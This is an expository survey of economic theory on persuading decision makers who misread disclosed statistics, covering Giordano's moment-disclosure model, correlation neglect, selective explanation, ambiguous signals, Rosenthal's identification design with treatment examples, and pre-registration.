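Giordano's prosecutor has two messages, m₁ and m₂, and always sends m₁. The prosecutor publishes the prior and one true statement, that a guilty defendant never receives m₂. This is like presenting a forensic test that is positive for everyone and disclosing only that it is positive for every guilty defendant.

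| | True process: m₁ | True process: m₂ | Judge's belief: m₁ | Judge's belief: m₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Innocent** | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Guilty** | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The published facts determine the guilty row, but for the innocent row they give only the total, 2/3. Under every loss in Giordano's class, the judge splits that total evenly between the two messages, in effect assuming a false-positive rate of 50%. After m₁, the judge puts the probability of guilt at (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2 and convicts. The judge would acquit after m₂, but the signal never sends m₂.

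The judge's belief matches the investigation that a prosecutor would choose if the judge knew the whole process. The judge believes that m₁ arrives with probability 2/3 and leads to a posterior of 1/2, while m₂ arrives with probability 1/3 and leads to a posterior of 0. The average posterior is 2/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 0 = 1/3, which equals the prior, so the judge's belief satisfies the averaging requirement of Bayesian persuasion. The judge expects to convict two thirds of defendants. Under the true process, the requirement fails because the posterior is always 1/2.

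The judge expects to reach the right verdict for 200 of 300 defendants, but actually convicts all 300 and is right about 100. If the judge had ignored the test and acquitted everyone, 200 verdicts would have been correct.

The prosecutor needs the statement about guilty defendants. If the prosecutor published only the prior, the judge would think both messages equally likely in either state, and so would learn nothing from m₁ and acquit.

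Publishing how often each message occurs would restore the cap of two thirds, whatever else the prosecutor disclosed. The selected belief would then have the correct message frequencies, so the posteriors would also average to the prior under the true process. In this example, the judge would learn that every defendant receives m₁ and would acquit them all.

More messages let the prosecutor overcome a lower prior or a stricter judge. Suppose that innocent defendants can receive any of n messages and guilty ones only m₁. If the prior probability of guilt is p, the judge's posterior after m₁ is

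p / (p + (1 − p)/n).

With a prior of 10%, nine messages raise the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty to 50%. With a prior of 1/3 and a judge who requires 90% certainty, 18 messages are enough. In both cases, the prosecutor still sends m₁ every time.

### Which actions a designer can induce

Giordano proves a general version of this result. If the prior and the payoffs are rational numbers, the designer can induce with certainty any action that is optimal at some belief giving every state positive probability. The designer can also implement any probability distribution over such actions, but cannot induce an action that isn't optimal at any belief.

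Suppose the designer wants each action b to occur with probability μ_b. The construction has five steps.

1. For each action b with μ_b > 0, choose a belief p_b at which b is optimal and which gives every state a positive, rational probability.
2. Create a block of messages for b. In state θ, allow only the first n_b(θ) messages of the block, where n_b(θ) = C_b · p₀(θ)/p_b(θ) and the constant C_b makes these counts whole numbers.
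3. Let the true process pick b with probability μ_b, whatever the state, and send the first message in its block. Publish which pairs of state and message never occur, and the probability p₀(θ)μ_b of each combination of state and block.
4. The decision maker spreads each of these probabilities evenly over the allowed messages, so each allowed pair gets p₀(θ)μ_b/n_b(θ) = μ_b p_b(θ)/C_b.
5. The first message in the block is possible in every state. After receiving it, the decision maker's belief is proportional to p_b(θ), so it equals p_b, and b is optimal.

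For the judge, p_b assigns probability 1/2 each to guilt and innocence. With C_b = 3/2, an innocent defendant can lead to two messages and a guilty one to only one, as in the example. When a state is more likely under the prior than the designer wants the decision maker to believe, the designer spreads that state's probability over more messages, so less of it falls on the message that the true process sends.

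Giordano states the result for the overall frequency of each action, but the same counting works if these frequencies depend on the state, provided they are positive and rational. Suppose a malicious prosecutor wants to convict 90% of innocent defendants and only 10% of guilty ones. The innocent defendants marked for conviction are 60% of all defendants, and the guilty ones are 3⅓%. The prosecutor creates a block of 18 messages for them, of which guilty defendants can receive only the first. Spreading the 60% evenly over the 18 messages also puts 3⅓% on the first, so the judge considers guilt and innocence equally likely there and convicts, despite knowing that 18 out of 19 defendants in this block are innocent. A second block of nine messages, in which innocent defendants can receive only the first, leads the judge to acquit the rest.

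### The exception for weakly dominated actions

An action is weakly dominated if some alternative, possibly a random mixture of actions, is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Such an action can be optimal, but only at a belief that gives some state zero probability.

Giordano's example has two equally likely states. Action a yields a payoff of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and action b always yields 1, so the decision maker is willing to take a only if certain of the first state. To induce a every time, the designer would have to send a message that leads to a in the second state too. Because the loss is steep, the decision maker would think the second state possible after that message and choose b. The designer can induce a at most half the time, by revealing the state and relying on the decision maker to break the tie in favour of a.

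The assumption of rational numbers matters only in borderline cases. If an action is strictly better than the others at some belief, it remains optimal at all nearby beliefs, and the designer can always induce one of them by choosing suitable message counts.

### Copies that pass for independent reports

A designer can also exceed the Bayesian limit while disclosing far more about each message. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, consider a decision maker who receives several signals and knows exactly how each one depends on the state, but wrongly believes that the signals are independent given the state. A decision maker who maximised Shannon entropy would hold the same belief if the designer published the joint distribution of the state and each signal separately, but nothing about how the signals relate to one another.

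Suppose the prosecutor submits m reports that are copies of a single test. The test is positive for all guilty defendants and for a share x of innocent ones. The judge thinks that an innocent defendant would get m positive reports with probability x^m, and therefore convicts if 2/3 · x^m is at most 1/3. Since the reports are copies, innocent defendants in fact get m positives with probability x, which can be as high as (1/2)^(1/m). The conviction rate is then

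1/3 + 2/3 · (1/2)^(1/m).

This is 67% with one report, 80% with two and 96% with ten. A judge who knew the reports were copies would acquit everyone if there were two or more.

Levy and colleagues prove that, as the number of signals grows, the designer can bring the decision maker arbitrarily close to any chosen belief with a probability that approaches 1. The chosen belief can differ by state. Copies of one signal are enough if the designer wants the same belief in every state, but not if the designer wants to convince the decision maker of the opposite of the truth.

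Suppose states 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the designer wants the decision maker to assign a probability of at least 2/3 to the wrong state. The designer can achieve this a third of the time with a single signal, but never more than half the time with copies of a signal, because a signal value that raises the probability of state 1 must occur more often in state 1 than in state 0.

With three signals that are each correct two thirds of the time, the designer can mislead the decision maker half the time. In half the cases, all three signals are correct. In the other half, two are wrong and one, chosen at random, is correct. Each signal is then correct with probability 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/3 = 2/3, as the decision maker knows. When two are wrong, the decision maker thinks the correct signal cancels out one of them and gives the wrong state a probability of 2/3. With ten signals that are each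 correct 60% of the time, the designer can mislead the decision maker two thirds of the time.

The same three signals would reveal the state to anyone who knew their joint distribution. For example, two signals pointing to 0 and one pointing to 1 occur only when the state is 1.

Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case, because the designer can commit to any correlation and the decision maker suspects none. Ten reports from one laboratory might well make a decision maker suspect correlation. Giordano's prosecutor needs only one message, but the judge must accept that the false-positive rate is missing.

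In both models the decision maker applies Bayes' rule correctly to a wrong belief about the signals. As *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) points out, Levy and colleagues' decision maker makes no mistake with a single signal, and the order of the signals doesn't matter. If the updating itself is biased, a single signal can lead to a mistake and the order can matter. In *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Kobayashi (2026) studies a judge who neglects base rates by raising the prior odds to a power below 1 at every update. If the power is 1/2, even a first report with no information moves the judge's probability of guilt from 33% to 41%. Kobayashi proves that the prosecutor can then get more convictions by communicating in two steps than in one.

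### Explaining only the incriminating evidence

In *Strategic interpretations*, Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen (2021) let the designer choose which parts of a message to explain. A message has K binary components. Along with the message, the designer discloses how some of its components depend on the state. The decision maker ignores the unexplained components and draws no conclusion from the designer's choice of what to explain.

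Suppose there are two pieces of evidence, a fingerprint and a witness. Both incriminate every guilty defendant, while exactly one, equally likely to be either, incriminates each innocent defendant. The prosecutor always explains one incriminating piece, choosing at random if both are incriminating. For the fingerprint, the prosecutor explains that it matches all guilty defendants and half of innocent ones. With a prior of 1/3, the judge's probability of guilt is (1/3)/(1/3 + 2/3 · 1/2) = 1/2, so the judge convicts everyone. A judge who understood both pieces would never make a mistake, because both incriminate only guilty defendants.

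This judge's posterior is 1/2 in every case, although the prior is 1/3. Unlike Giordano's judge, who interprets all messages with one belief q, this judge uses different statistics depending on what the prosecutor explains. Those statistics need not be consistent with any single belief, so the posteriors may not average to the prior even from the judge's own point of view.

With more evidence, the best strategy is to have about half of the K pieces incriminate each innocent defendant and to explain exactly those pieces. Let S be the number of ways to choose K/2 pieces out of K, rounding K/2 down if K is odd. Any one combination then incriminates all guilty defendants but only 1/S of innocent ones. Eliaz and colleagues show in a 2019 version of the paper that the highest possible conviction rate is the smaller of 1 and p(1 + S), where p is the prior probability of guilt. Four pieces are enough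 to convict everyone if p is at least 1/7, and ten are enough if p is at least 1/253.

The number S comes from Sperner's theorem in combinatorics. If the prosecutor sometimes explained the fingerprint alone and sometimes the fingerprint and the witness together, every innocent defendant in the second group would also have a matching fingerprint. A match would then be more common among the innocent and therefore less convincing. So the prosecutor wants as many combinations as possible, none of which contains another. By the theorem, the largest such collection consists of all combinations of half the pieces.

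The following table compares this method with using copied reports when 10% of defendants are guilty. If the judge fully understood the prosecutor's methods, the prosecutor could convict at most 20% of defendants.

| Conviction rate with a prior of 10% | 1 signal | 2 signals | 4 signals | 10 signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies that the judge treats as independent | 20% | 40% | 62% | 82% |
| Selective explanation | 20% | 30% | 70% | 100% |

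In the 2019 version, Eliaz and colleagues also consider a designer who explains several components separately to a decision maker who neglects their correlation. They conjecture that this cannot outperform their best strategy. That may be true if the aim is to convict everyone, but the column for two signals shows that separate explanations can sometimes achieve a higher conviction rate.

When selective explanation convinces the judge in every case, the prosecutor doesn't need to commit to a strategy in advance, because no other message could do better. The same applies to Giordano's prosecutor, who always sends the one message that leads to a conviction. In both models, the published statistics still have to be accurate.

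Some judges may notice the selection and understand the prosecutor's whole strategy. With two pieces of evidence and a prior of 1/3, the highest possible conviction rate falls from 100% to 83% if a quarter of judges do, and to the standard 67% if at least half do.

### Deliberately ambiguous signals

In *Ambiguous Persuasion*, Beauchêne, Li and Li (2018) let the designer make the signal ambiguous. The designer commits to a set of signals, and a third party picks which one to use by drawing from an urn whose contents nobody knows. The decision maker updates the prior separately for each signal in the set, which gives a set of posteriors, and then takes the action with the best worst-case payoff. The designer also judges each plan by its worst-case payoff.

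Cheng (2020), in a paper also called *Ambiguous Persuasion*, illustrates the mechanism with a voter who chooses between the status quo, which pays 0, and a new policy, which pays 1 in one state and −0.5 in the other. The states are equally likely, so without further information the voter prefers the new policy. A politician who wants to keep the status quo can succeed at most three quarters of the time with an ordinary signal.

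Now suppose the politician uses a signal that sends a different message in each of the two states, but the voter doesn't know which message stands for which state. After either message, one possible reading is that the new policy is certain to be bad. The policy's worst-case payoff is therefore −0.5, so the voter always keeps the status quo.

Ambiguity is also a problem for the designer, who doesn't know which signal is in use either. In one of Beauchêne and colleagues' examples, a drug company earns 1 if a doctor prescribes its new drug, 0 for its old drug and −1 for a competitor's generic. The new drug is equally likely to be good or bad. The doctor is willing to prescribe the new drug if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4, and switches to the generic if that probability is below 1/4. With an ordinary signal, the company can earn at most 1/2 on average.

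A signal with posteriors of 0 and 3/4 would produce the favourable message two thirds of the time, but the doctor would switch to the generic after the unfavourable one. The company can prevent this by adding a second possible signal, with posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4. After an unfavourable message, the doctor then cannot rule out a probability of 1/4. At that probability the generic is no better than the old drug, so the doctor is willing to prescribe the old drug. The company earns 2/3 if the first signal is in use but only 1/2 if the second is, so its worst case is no better than before.

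Beauchêne and colleagues solve this problem with synonyms, which are different messages that leave the decision maker with the same set of posteriors. Suppose each message can arrive on white or blue paper, and the third party follows one of two procedures. Procedure A uses the first signal on white paper 99% of the time and the second on blue paper 1% of the time. Procedure B is the same with the colours swapped. The doctor cannot tell from the colour which signal produced the message, so both posteriors remain possible. But both procedures nearly always use the first signal, so the company earns almost 2/3 under either.

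In Giordano's model, extra versions of a message change what the decision maker believes, whereas here they leave the set of posteriors unchanged and protect the designer.

### Whether the decision maker plans ahead

Cheng objects that ambiguous signals work only on people who abandon their own plans. Before any message arrives, the voter can calculate that choosing the new policy after every message yields 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · (−0.5) = 0.25 on average, whichever signal is in use. Keeping the status quo yields 0. A voter who sticks to the better plan therefore always chooses the new policy, which leaves the politician worse off than with an ordinary signal.

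Cheng proves that ambiguity never helps the designer if the decision maker chooses the best plan in advance and follows it, and both sides judge plans by the worst case. By the minimax theorem, the plan that is best against the whole set of signals is also a best response to one particular signal in the set. The designer could therefore use that signal alone, get the same response, and do at least as well as in the worst case over the whole set.

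The result also holds for decision makers with other forms of aversion to ambiguity, but it requires a designer who plans for the worst case. Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues show that other designers can sometimes gain even when the decision maker follows an advance plan. This requires the set to include two signals that both sides rank in the same order. A cautious decision maker acts as if the worse signal were more likely, while a less cautious designer gives more weight to the better one.

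In a reply to the objection, Pahlke (2024) lets the decision maker suspect that the choice of signal is correlated with the state. As Cheng explains, this enlarges the set of distributions the decision maker considers enough that the choices made after each message are also optimal as an advance plan. The designer then gains as much as in Beauchêne and colleagues' model. In the voter example, however, keeping the status quo can be the best advance plan only if the voter thinks, before hearing anything, that the bad state might have a probability of at least 2/3. The voter must therefore doubt the prior of 1/2, which was supposed to be known.

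Shishkin and Ortoleva (2023) tested the voter's decision problem in a laboratory. Cheng reports that most of their subjects chose the action that was best in advance, so a politician who relied on this kind of ambiguity would have failed to persuade most of them. This objection doesn't apply to Giordano's judge, whose plan to convict after m₁ is still optimal when m₁ arrives.

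## Persuading one decision maker who plans for the worst case

In *Identification Design*, Rosenthal studies a designer who publishes statistics about a whole population. The decision maker sees all the data and then chooses once, so the designer doesn't need the decision maker to abandon earlier plans.

The decision maker has no prior but accepts assumptions that limit which distributions over states are admissible. The plausible set contains only admissible distributions. The designer knows the true distribution η and publishes how often each message of a signal occurs in the population. U(a, ν) is the average payoff of action a if the true distribution is ν. The decision maker can also choose a random mixture of actions, and breaks ties in the designer's favor.

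### A treatment that looks safer

In Rosenthal's main example, a policymaker decides whether to treat a population and wants the highest average outcome, where a good outcome counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. The designer has data on past patients from two groups, such as those with severe disease and those with mild disease.

| | Severe, untreated | Mild, untreated | Severe, treated | Mild, treated |
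|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad outcome** | 40% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| **Good outcome** | 0% | 5% | 0% | 10% |

The policymaker assumes that treated and untreated patients in the same group are otherwise alike, and that each group contains both. Severe patients, who make up half the population, never do well. Among mild patients, half of the untreated do well (5 out of 10), but only a quarter of the treated do (10 out of 40). The average outcome is therefore 1/2 · 1/2 = 0.25 without treatment and 1/2 · 1/4 = 0.125 with it, so a policymaker who sees the full table doesn't treat.

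Now suppose the designer removes each patient's group from the data and publishes only treatments and outcomes. The policymaker learns that half the population was treated, that 5% of the population went untreated and did well, and that 10% were treated and did well. To evaluate a policy of treating no one, the policymaker must guess how the treated half would have done without treatment. In the worst case, nearly all of them belong to a group with only a handful of untreated patients, who all did badly. The average outcome without treatment could then be as low as 0.05. By the same reasoning, the average with treatment could be as low as 0.10. The policymaker therefore treats everyone and gets an average outcome of 0.125 instead of 0.25.

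Despite being cautious, the policymaker here makes the same mistaken choice as someone who just compares the raw success rates, which are 20% for treated patients and 10% for untreated ones.

The designer can achieve the same result while hiding much less. Suppose the designer publishes the whole table but merges the two outcomes for mild, untreated patients, so that the policymaker knows these patients make up 10% of the population but not how they fared. The policymaker then knows six of the seven free numbers that describe the full table. The average outcome with treatment is 0.125. Without treatment, as far as the policymaker knows, it could be anything from 0, if all the mild, untreated patients did badly, to 0.5, if they all did well. The policymaker therefore treats everyone again.

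The merged table would not mislead a decision maker who follows Giordano's rule. Under every loss in his class, they would split the 10% evenly between good and bad outcomes, which is the true split, and would not treat. But deleting the group would mislead them, because they would spread each published percentage evenly over the two groups and expect averages of 0.1 without treatment and 0.2 with it.

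### When the designer can implement anything

Rosenthal calls a decision problem manipulable if the designer can implement every action under every admissible true distribution. He proves that this holds if and only if all actions, including random mixtures, have the same worst-case payoff over the admissible distributions. In that case, the designer never needs to hide more than one dimension of the distribution, so the plausible distributions lie on a line through η.

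To see why equal worst cases are necessary, suppose that action b yields at least 3 under every admissible distribution, while action a yields only 1 under one of them, and that this one is the true distribution. The truth remains plausible whatever the designer publishes, so the worst case for a is at most 1. Disclosure can only shrink the set of distributions the decision maker considers, so the worst case for b is still at least 3, and no disclosure can make the decision maker choose a.

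For the converse, suppose that every action has the same worst-case payoff w. If the designer published nothing, all actions would be tied, and the decision maker would break the tie in the designer's favor. To create the same tie by hiding only one dimension, the designer needs a single distribution that is the worst case for every action.

With finitely many actions, one can find such a distribution from a mixture that gives every action positive probability. The mixture's worst-case payoff is also w, so its payoff is exactly w under some admissible distribution ν*. No action in the mixture gives less than w under ν*, and the average is w, so every action gives exactly w. The designer then publishes everything except the difference between η and ν*. This leaves ν* plausible, so all actions tie with a worst-case payoff of w.

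The condition has to include mixtures. If someone bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with unknown proportions of red and black balls, either bet is certain to lose in the worst case. But tossing a coin to choose the colour wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so this problem isn't manipulable.

### Treatment decisions in general

Choosing a treatment is manipulable with any number of treatments, outcomes and patient groups. The policymaker's assumptions concern how patients came to receive each treatment, and they don't rule out a distribution in which every patient would have the worst possible outcome under every treatment. Randomising between treatments would then give the worst outcome too, so it offers no protection, unlike in the urn example.

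A policymaker who is indifferent between treatments might not choose the one the designer wants. But Rosenthal proves that the designer can make the policymaker strictly prefer that treatment, unless it gives everyone the worst outcome.

The designer starts from the true distribution and gives everyone who received a different treatment the worst possible outcome, leaving the data on the chosen treatment unchanged. The designer then hides only the difference between the true distribution and this altered one. In the earlier example, the only untreated patients who did well had mild disease, so hiding the difference means merging their two outcomes. If untreated patients in several groups did well, the policymaker would learn their success rates only up to a common factor. For example, the policymaker might learn that the success rate among untreated patients was twice as high in one group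 as in another, but not whether the rates were 80% and 40% or both close to zero.

Suppose that all untreated patients recover, but only 1% of treated patients do. If the designer discloses only the recovery rate for treated patients, a policymaker who plans for the worst case will treat everyone, because the recovery rate without treatment might be zero. Later results won't expose the manipulation, because 1% of patients will recover, which matches the disclosed rate.

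Rosenthal shows in *Prior-Free Blackwell* that more data never lower the payoff a worst-case decision maker can guarantee. But more data can lower the payoff the decision maker actually gets. With no data, the policymaker in the main example can guarantee only 0 and is indifferent, so they might choose not to treat and get 0.25. The merged table raises the guarantee to 0.125, and the policymaker then chooses a treatment that yields 0.125.

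### When some actions are safer than others

If worst-case payoffs differ, the designer can still implement some actions. Rosenthal characterises these actions for decision makers whose average payoff is linear in the distribution, provided the admissible set is closed and contains every mixture of its members.

An action α is implementable when the truth is η if and only if there is an admissible distribution ν such that

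U(α, ν) ≥ U(β, ν) for every action β, and

U(α, ν) ≤ U(α, ν′) for every admissible ν′ on the line through η and ν.

In words, α must be the best action under ν, and ν must be the worst case for α on the line connecting ν to the truth, η. Since payoffs are linear, the second condition holds in two situations. Either α has the same payoff under ν as under η, or it has a lower payoff under ν and the line leaves the admissible set at ν, so no worse point on the line is admissible.

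The conditions are sufficient because the designer can hide only the direction from η to ν. The worst case for α is then U(α, ν). Any other action yields at most U(α, ν) under ν, and since ν is plausible, that action's worst case is no better than α's.

They are necessary because of the minimax theorem. If a worst-case decision maker chooses α when facing some plausible set, that set contains a distribution ν that is the worst case for α and to which α is a best response. The line through η and ν is part of what the designer has hidden. If the designer reveals everything else, the plausible set shrinks but still contains ν, so the decision maker still chooses α. Hiding one dimension is therefore enough here too.

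A judge must apply one rule to a whole population of defendants and wants to maximise the share of correct verdicts, but doesn't know how many defendants are guilty. If a share g are guilty, convicting everyone is right for a share g of defendants and acquitting everyone is right for 1 − g. Each of these rules gets every verdict wrong in its worst case, but convicting at random with probability 1/2 is right half the time whatever g is.

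Suppose a third of defendants are in fact guilty. Convicting everyone is the best rule only if g is at least 1/2, and under such a ν it is right at least half the time. Under the truth it is right only a third of the time. It therefore does better under ν than under the truth, which violates the second condition, so the prosecutor cannot get the judge to convict everyone. The highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve is 50%, by publishing nothing.

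Suppose someone wants the judge to convict with probability 1/4. This rule is optimal only at g = 1/2, where it is right half the time. It is right 7/12 of the time under the true distribution, so it does worse at g = 1/2, as required. But if the data distinguish only guilty and innocent defendants, the line continues to g = 1, where the rule is right only a quarter of the time.

The designer can solve this problem by using information that has no bearing on the verdict, such as file numbers. Suppose the designer puts all guilty defendants and a quarter of the innocent ones, chosen by file number, in one class and reports that everyone outside it is innocent. The class makes up half the population, so g can be anything from 0 to 1/2. All conviction probabilities from 0 to 1/2 now have the same worst case, in which the judge is right half the time, and the judge is willing to choose 1/4.

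An earlier version of Rosenthal's paper shows that the second condition reduces to U(α, η) ≥ U(α, ν) whenever each state has a duplicate with the same payoffs and the designer can condition messages on which of the two occurred.

The characterisation also implies that an implementable action has an average payoff at least as high as the decision maker could guarantee without any data. The judge is therefore right at least half the time, whereas Giordano's judge, who convicted everyone, was right only a third of the time. In treatment decisions, this gives no protection, because the decision maker can guarantee only the worst possible outcome.

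### Minimising regret

A worst-case policymaker rejects an action because it might turn out terribly, even if the alternative would then be just as bad. A policymaker who minimises regret instead considers how much better the best action could have been. The regret of an action under a distribution is the highest payoff any action gives under that distribution minus the payoff of the chosen action, and the policymaker picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

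If this policymaker has to give everyone the same treatment, Rosenthal shows that the designer can still implement any treatment by publishing nothing. Any treatment could then be the one that always fails while the others always succeed, so all treatments have the same largest possible regret.

If the policymaker can randomise, however, the designer cannot get them to choose some treatments. Suppose a drug never works and patients always recover without it. Whatever the designer publishes, the policymaker still considers the truth plausible, so giving everyone the drug has a maximum regret of 1. Treating half the population has a maximum regret of at most 1/2, so no disclosure can lead the policymaker to treat everyone.

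The table below applies both rules to the example with severe and mild disease. The last column assumes the policymaker minimises regret and can treat a random share of the population.

| What the designer publishes | Average without treatment | Average with treatment | Worst-case choice | Share treated to minimise regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.25 | 0.125 | Treat no one | 0% |
| All but mild, untreated outcomes | 0 to 0.5 | 0.125 | Treat everyone | 25% |
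| Treatments and outcomes only | 0.05 to 0.55 | 0.10 to 0.60 | Treat everyone | 55% |
| Nothing | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Indifferent | 50% |

With the merged table, the largest possible loss relative to the alternative is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375 from treating everyone and 0.125 from treating no one. Treating a quarter of the population makes the two worst-case losses equal, since 0.25 · 0.375 = 0.75 · 0.125. A policymaker who could not randomise would treat no one, so the most discreet manipulation fails under this rule. Deleting the group still works on such a policymaker, because the largest possible loss is then 0.55 from treating no one and 0.45 from treating everyone.

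### Leaving out columns

Researchers rarely merge two outcomes in a single group. They more often publish outcomes and treatments with some patient characteristics and leave out others. The earlier version of Rosenthal's paper examines a designer who can choose only which characteristics to include.

This designer cannot implement every treatment. If all treated patients recovered and no untreated patients did, every version of the table shows this. Each hidden group contains some treated patients, all of whom recovered, so treatment must work in every group.

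The data determine the average outcome of every treatment, whatever the true distribution, if and only if the chance of receiving each treatment depends only on published characteristics. In a completely randomised trial, that chance doesn't depend on any characteristics, so omitting them does no harm. In a school admissions lottery that favours some applicants, the designer must publish each applicant's priority group but need not publish the admission probabilities.

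In observational studies, the omitted characteristics might have affected who received treatment. If they can take enough different values, the worst-case average outcome of treatment a is

L(a) = Σ y · η(y, a, z) + Σ m(a, z) · r(a, z).

The first sum, over outcomes y and published groups z, adds up the outcomes of people who received a. In the second sum, over the groups, r(a, z) is the share of the population that is in group z but did not receive a, and m(a, z) is the worst outcome observed among those in the group who did. The policymaker can't assume anything worse than m(a, z), because people in the same hidden group are alike and every hidden group contains some recipients of a. The policymaker chooses the treatment with the highest L.

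When each outcome is either good or bad and both occur under each treatment in every published group, the second sum is zero. L(a) is then the share of the whole population that received a and did well, so the policymaker compares numbers of successes rather than success rates. Suppose that 10% of patients received a new drug and 80% of them recovered, while only 10% of the others did. Patients who recovered with the drug make up 8% of the population and those who recovered without it make up 9%, so the policymaker rejects the drug. Leaving out characteristics favours whichever treatment was more common.

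Publishing more characteristics narrows the range of possible averages for each treatment. But a designer can still affect which treatment has the higher worst case by choosing which characteristics to publish. Rosenthal recommends scepticism about anything other than a table of outcomes, treatments and some set of characteristics. This standard would rule out the merged table.

### Pre-registration

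The designer in these results chooses what to disclose after seeing the data. Pre-registration limits this choice by having researchers commit to their outcome measures or analysis before they have results. As Rosenthal notes, US law has since 2007 required many clinical trials to be registered within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The Food and Drug Administration also recommends that researchers specify how they will adjust for patient characteristics before they see comparative results. Casey, Glennerster and Miguel reported in 2012 that their registered plan ruled out analyses that would have made the same programme look either good or bad for local institutions.

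Rosenthal also cites evidence that researchers use the freedom they have. Lenz and Sahn found that over 30% of the observational studies they sampled from a leading political science journal reached statistical significance only after adding control variables, without disclosing or justifying the larger effects this produced. This supports the model only indirectly, because statistical significance depends on sample size, while Rosenthal's policymaker sees the whole population.

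Committing in advance does not prevent every manipulation. If a designer commits to publishing only the outcomes of treated patients, a policymaker who plans for the worst case will choose to treat almost regardless of the data. Registration therefore also needs rules about what a plan must include, such as outcomes for the comparison group.

### Explanations that cannot help or mislead

Yang, Yoder and Zentefis (2025), in *Explaining Models*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that partial information has no effect on a worst-case decision maker. They consider a complicated model of how outputs depend on inputs, such as how a policy's effect varies with people's ages and incomes. The decision maker can understand only simpler models described by a finite list of coefficients, such as straight lines. An explainer is a linear rule that replaces the complicated model with a simple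 one and leaves any model that is already simple unchanged.

Ordinary least squares regression is a perfect explanation for a decision maker who cares about the average output. A regression with a constant term has errors that average zero, so the fitted line has the same average output as the true model. If inputs and outputs affect the payoff separately, the decision maker can treat the line as the truth and still choose the best action.

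This result requires the regression to use the same distribution of inputs that determines the decision maker's payoff. Yang and colleagues prove that there are always sampling distributions arbitrarily close to the right one for which the regression reveals nothing useful about the average, unless the decision maker can rule out some possible true models in advance.

No explanation helps someone who cares about the worst-off person. Suppose the regression line relates a policy's effect to age, measured continuously. Changing the effect at one exact age does not alter the line, so the policy could be disastrous at that age. Yang and colleagues prove that for every explainer, any output value, and all but finitely many inputs, some model that fits the explanation gives that output at that input. The worst case for each action is therefore the same with or without the explanation, however many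 coefficients it contains.

Explanations can also leave every worst case unchanged for a decision maker who cares about averages but is unsure how inputs are distributed. This happens if the set of distributions they consider has more dimensions than the set of simple models.

Rosenthal's designer has influence because disclosure can change the worst case for one action more than for another. Rosenthal's model has finitely many states, so the designer can fully reveal the average outcome of one treatment while leaving the others in doubt. In the setting of Yang and colleagues, a finite list of coefficients always leaves infinitely many dimensions hidden, and the worst case for every action does not change. A designer who chose the explanation could therefore neither help nor mislead the decision maker.

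The two settings also involve different kinds of caution. Rosenthal's policymaker cares about the average patient and is cautious only about what the data leave undetermined. If such a policymaker knew the distribution of inputs and received a least-squares explanation, they would have no reason for caution, because the explanation would determine the average for every action.

Yang and colleagues suggest two ways to help a decision maker who cares about the worst input. One is to use theory to rule out some models, such as by showing that the effect of a treatment never falls with age. The other is to give a recommendation instead of an explanation, since an adviser who understands the true model can name the best action. This requires the adviser to know the decision maker's payoffs and have no reason to recommend a different action.

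## What happens when the distribution is uncertain or players can learn it

Nearly all the results so far assume that the designer knows the true process, and that players take the disclosed moments at face value and act once. In practice, the designer may know less than the players, and the process may change after the designer publishes the statistics. Players may also ask why the designer chose those statistics, or collect their own data.

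### A true process that changes

In Giordano's model, players' beliefs and best responses depend on the true process η only through the disclosed moments. If η changes but the moments stay the same, players respond to each message as before. The outcome changes only because the messages occur with different frequencies.

In the firms' game of Chicken, the analyst publishes only that the two firms are never both told to "expand". Each firm then expects to earn about 4.67, but their actual earnings depend on the process.

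| True process | Firm 1's average | Firm 2's average | Most that firm 1 could gain by disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always hear "small" | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Only firm 1 hears "expand" | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Only firm 2 hears "expand" | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| All three cells equally often | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0 |

Average payoffs are linear in η, so every other process that fits the statement gives a weighted average of the payoffs in the first three rows. The firms' combined payoff therefore stays between 9 and 10, although either firm alone could earn as little as 2. The two divisions that know only how often each of them hears A face more risk, because the processes that fit the published frequencies can give each of them any payoff from 0 to 1.

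Small changes in a published moment can be harmless too. Suppose both firms hear "expand" with probability x, and the analyst publishes x. The firms spread the remaining probability evenly over the other three message pairs. A firm that hears "small" still thinks its rival is equally likely to have heard either message, and a firm that hears "expand" obeys as long as x is at most 1/4. But the firm that hears "small" is exactly indifferent, so it would expand if the published numbers made it even slightly more likely that its rival had also heard "small".

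### Asking why the designer chose these statistics

In Rosenthal's model of identification design, a policymaker who plans for the worst case might know that the designer has seen the full data and wants everyone treated. Rosenthal proves that, in manipulable problems, the designer can always choose a disclosure from which such a policymaker learns nothing beyond what is disclosed, even by considering what the designer left out.

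If any distribution ν in the plausible set were the truth, the same signal would produce the same published data, so the policymaker would face the same plausible set and make the same choice. In a manipulable problem, that choice is the designer's favourite action. The disclosure is therefore optimal for the designer under every plausible distribution, and the policymaker cannot use the designer's motives to rule any of them out. In other problems, the designer may have to accept a less preferred action. A different disclosure might then be better for the designer under some ν, which would give the policymaker a reason to reject ν.

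The result shows that such a disclosure exists, but not that every designer will behave as it requires. In the example with severe and mild disease, the designer merges the two outcomes of mild, untreated patients. Let s be the share of these patients who did well. The average outcome is s/2 without treatment and 0.125 with it, so if s is at most 1/4, the designer can publish the full table and the policymaker will still treat everyone. If designers always did this when they could, the policymaker would infer from a merged table that s was above 1/4 and that not treating was better. The manipulation therefore works only if designers also merge the outcomes when s is at most 1/4. In that case they are indifferent between merging and publishing the full table, because the policymaker treats everyone either way.

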